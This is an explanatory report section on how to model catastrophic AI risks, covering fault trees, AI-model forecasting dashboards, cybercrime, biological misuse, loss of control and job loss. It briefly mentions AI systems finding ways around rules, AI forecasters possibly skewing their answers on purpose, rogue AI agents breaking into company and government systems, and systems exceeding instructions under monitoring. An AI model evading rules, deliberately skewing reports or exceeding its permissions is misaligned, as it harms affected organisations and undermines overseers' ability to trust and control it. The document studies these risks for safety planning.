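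Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should require deterministic proofs of safety against them. They admit that nobody can supply such proofs for current systems. Developers train these systems instead of designing each part, so engineers can't list every possible accident to test. AI systems also sometimes find ways around rules, and developers can't safely stage a real loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI.

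Demanding zero probability is stricter than what industries such as aviation require. An aircraft that can climb after losing an engine can still crash for other reasons, so the test guarantees only that the design copes with losing an engine. Similarly limited guarantees may be possible sooner for AI if they concern the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. For example, engineers don't need to know how an AI system works to check that a laboratory's DNA synthesiser is not connected to any network.

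A fault tree can help regulators set safety requirements even without agreed probabilities. Analysts use it to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. If one of these sets contains a single failure, a regulator can require a second barrier.

### Forecasts without a model

Forecasters can also estimate the total risk directly, without an explicit structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On 10 September 2026, the median was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by the end of 2030, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of the people in the world. The median for 2050 was 6%. The institute's panel of human experts had given 0.3% and 2% a few months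 earlier.

The best argument for the dashboard is accuracy. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. The dashboard also covers much smaller losses, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from these because we can observe them. But accurate forecasts of billion-dollar losses don't establish that forecasts of events a thousand times worse will be accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, but Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and considers the panel extremely valuable.

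Unlike a causal chain, a direct forecast doesn't show the steps behind its estimate. For 2050, Opus 5 gives 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gives 7.5%, but readers can't tell from these numbers which step accounts for the difference. Carlsmith's argument is divided into six premises, so readers who disagree with it can find the premise they dispute.

The dashboard includes some conditional forecasts. If AI progress over six months is faster than expected, at each model's own 75th percentile, the forecast risk by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Slowing progress might not lower the risk by a similar factor, because a world with faster progress might also have weaker rules. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this difference between conditional and causal questions, and reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional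 questions than on ordinary ones. For now, direct forecasts are a weak basis for choosing safeguards.

Small changes in the question can also produce very different figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in a study by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Without a shared structure, nobody can tell how much of the gap between these estimates and 0.3% comes from that definition and how much from the choice of experts.

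Workshop participants also worried that AI forecasters may share the faults of the systems they assess, or even deliberately skew their answers. Direct forecasts are still an easy way to track changes and to check a structured model's total. If the two differ by a factor of ten, the modeller should find out why before publishing either.

### AI-enabled cybercrime

For cybercrime, a modeller can start with a causal chain for each common type of attack and add one node for the attacker's AI tool. Past attacks supply a baseline, trials can measure the individual steps, and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue gives different teams the same list of steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes direct forecasts of losses from cybercrime, which can be used to check the total.

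A simulation over time is worthwhile if records that include failed attempts show that each success attracts more attackers. If attacks move to another route soon after firms strengthen one, the modeller needs to represent the attackers' choices. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishers who learn from their first 100 failures and do better on the 101st attempt. If the records show this pattern, the modeller can't give every attempt the same chance of success.

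### Biological misuse

A causal chain like Righetti's, estimated separately for groups with different skills, is a sensible start for biological misuse, because deliberate epidemics are too rare to fit a model to historical data. Its results can be roughly compared with direct forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold increase, compared with Righetti's sevenfold increase for a narrower category of attack. The similarity is mildly reassuring, though the two studies assume different advances in AI.

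The chain also needs a term for which AI model the attacker can use. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses a "pre-mortem" in which he and his co-authors worked through how AI could contribute to a major terrorist attack. He expects the AI to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. A developer's safeguards may therefore have little effect on the total risk if attackers can use a capable open model instead.

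An uplift trial could justify moving from a causal chain to a Bayesian network. If the same participants improved at planning, laboratory work and troubleshooting, AI help would be a common cause, and multiplying the average success rates for each step would understate the risk. If participants improved at only one step, a causal chain would be enough.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the risk with the least evidence, so a detailed network would be mostly guesses. Written scenarios are a better start, including those that safety engineers find by asking how feedback could be late or wrong. These can be paired with a pass-or-fail test of whether the safeguards would hold if the system tried to defeat them. A short chain like Carlsmith's can organise the disagreement about whether a system would try. Any overall probability is better treated as a forecast than a measurement.

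According to the Harvard Gazette, rogue AI agents built by four large developers broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026. Counts of such breaches could supply one part of a model, though they don't show how close any breach came to a lasting loss of control. A Bayesian network would be justified once developers could measure how often systems exceed their instructions and how often monitoring catches them, and found that the two were related. Evidence that uncooperative behaviour passes from one generation of AI systems to the next would justify a simulation over time.

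### Job loss and other slow harms

The workshop excluded job losses and algorithmic bias, and most of the model structures in this field fit them badly. Unemployment involves no attacker and no single event that succeeds or fails. Direct judgement is also a poor fit. According to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*, the 272 experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with practical safeguards. A government planning retraining can't tell from this figure how many people would be out of work.

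The simplest useful structure here is a small system dynamics model. Suppose 1% of workers in some occupations lose their jobs each month, and 10% of those out of work find new ones. The share out of work settles at:

job-loss rate / (job-loss rate + rehiring rate) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 9.1%

If the job-loss rate was 0.5% before AI, the share was 4.8%, so AI has nearly doubled it to 9.1%. Halving the rehiring rate would raise the share to 16.7%, the same as doubling the job-loss rate.

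Evidence that some workers take much longer than others to find new jobs would justify a more detailed model. If half of them have an 18% chance of finding a job each month and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 10%, but the share out of work settles at 5.3% in the first group and 33.3% in the second, or 19.3% overall. That is more than twice the estimate based on the average. The slower group would also take almost two years to get halfway to its final level, so a model with a one-year horizon would miss most of the harm.
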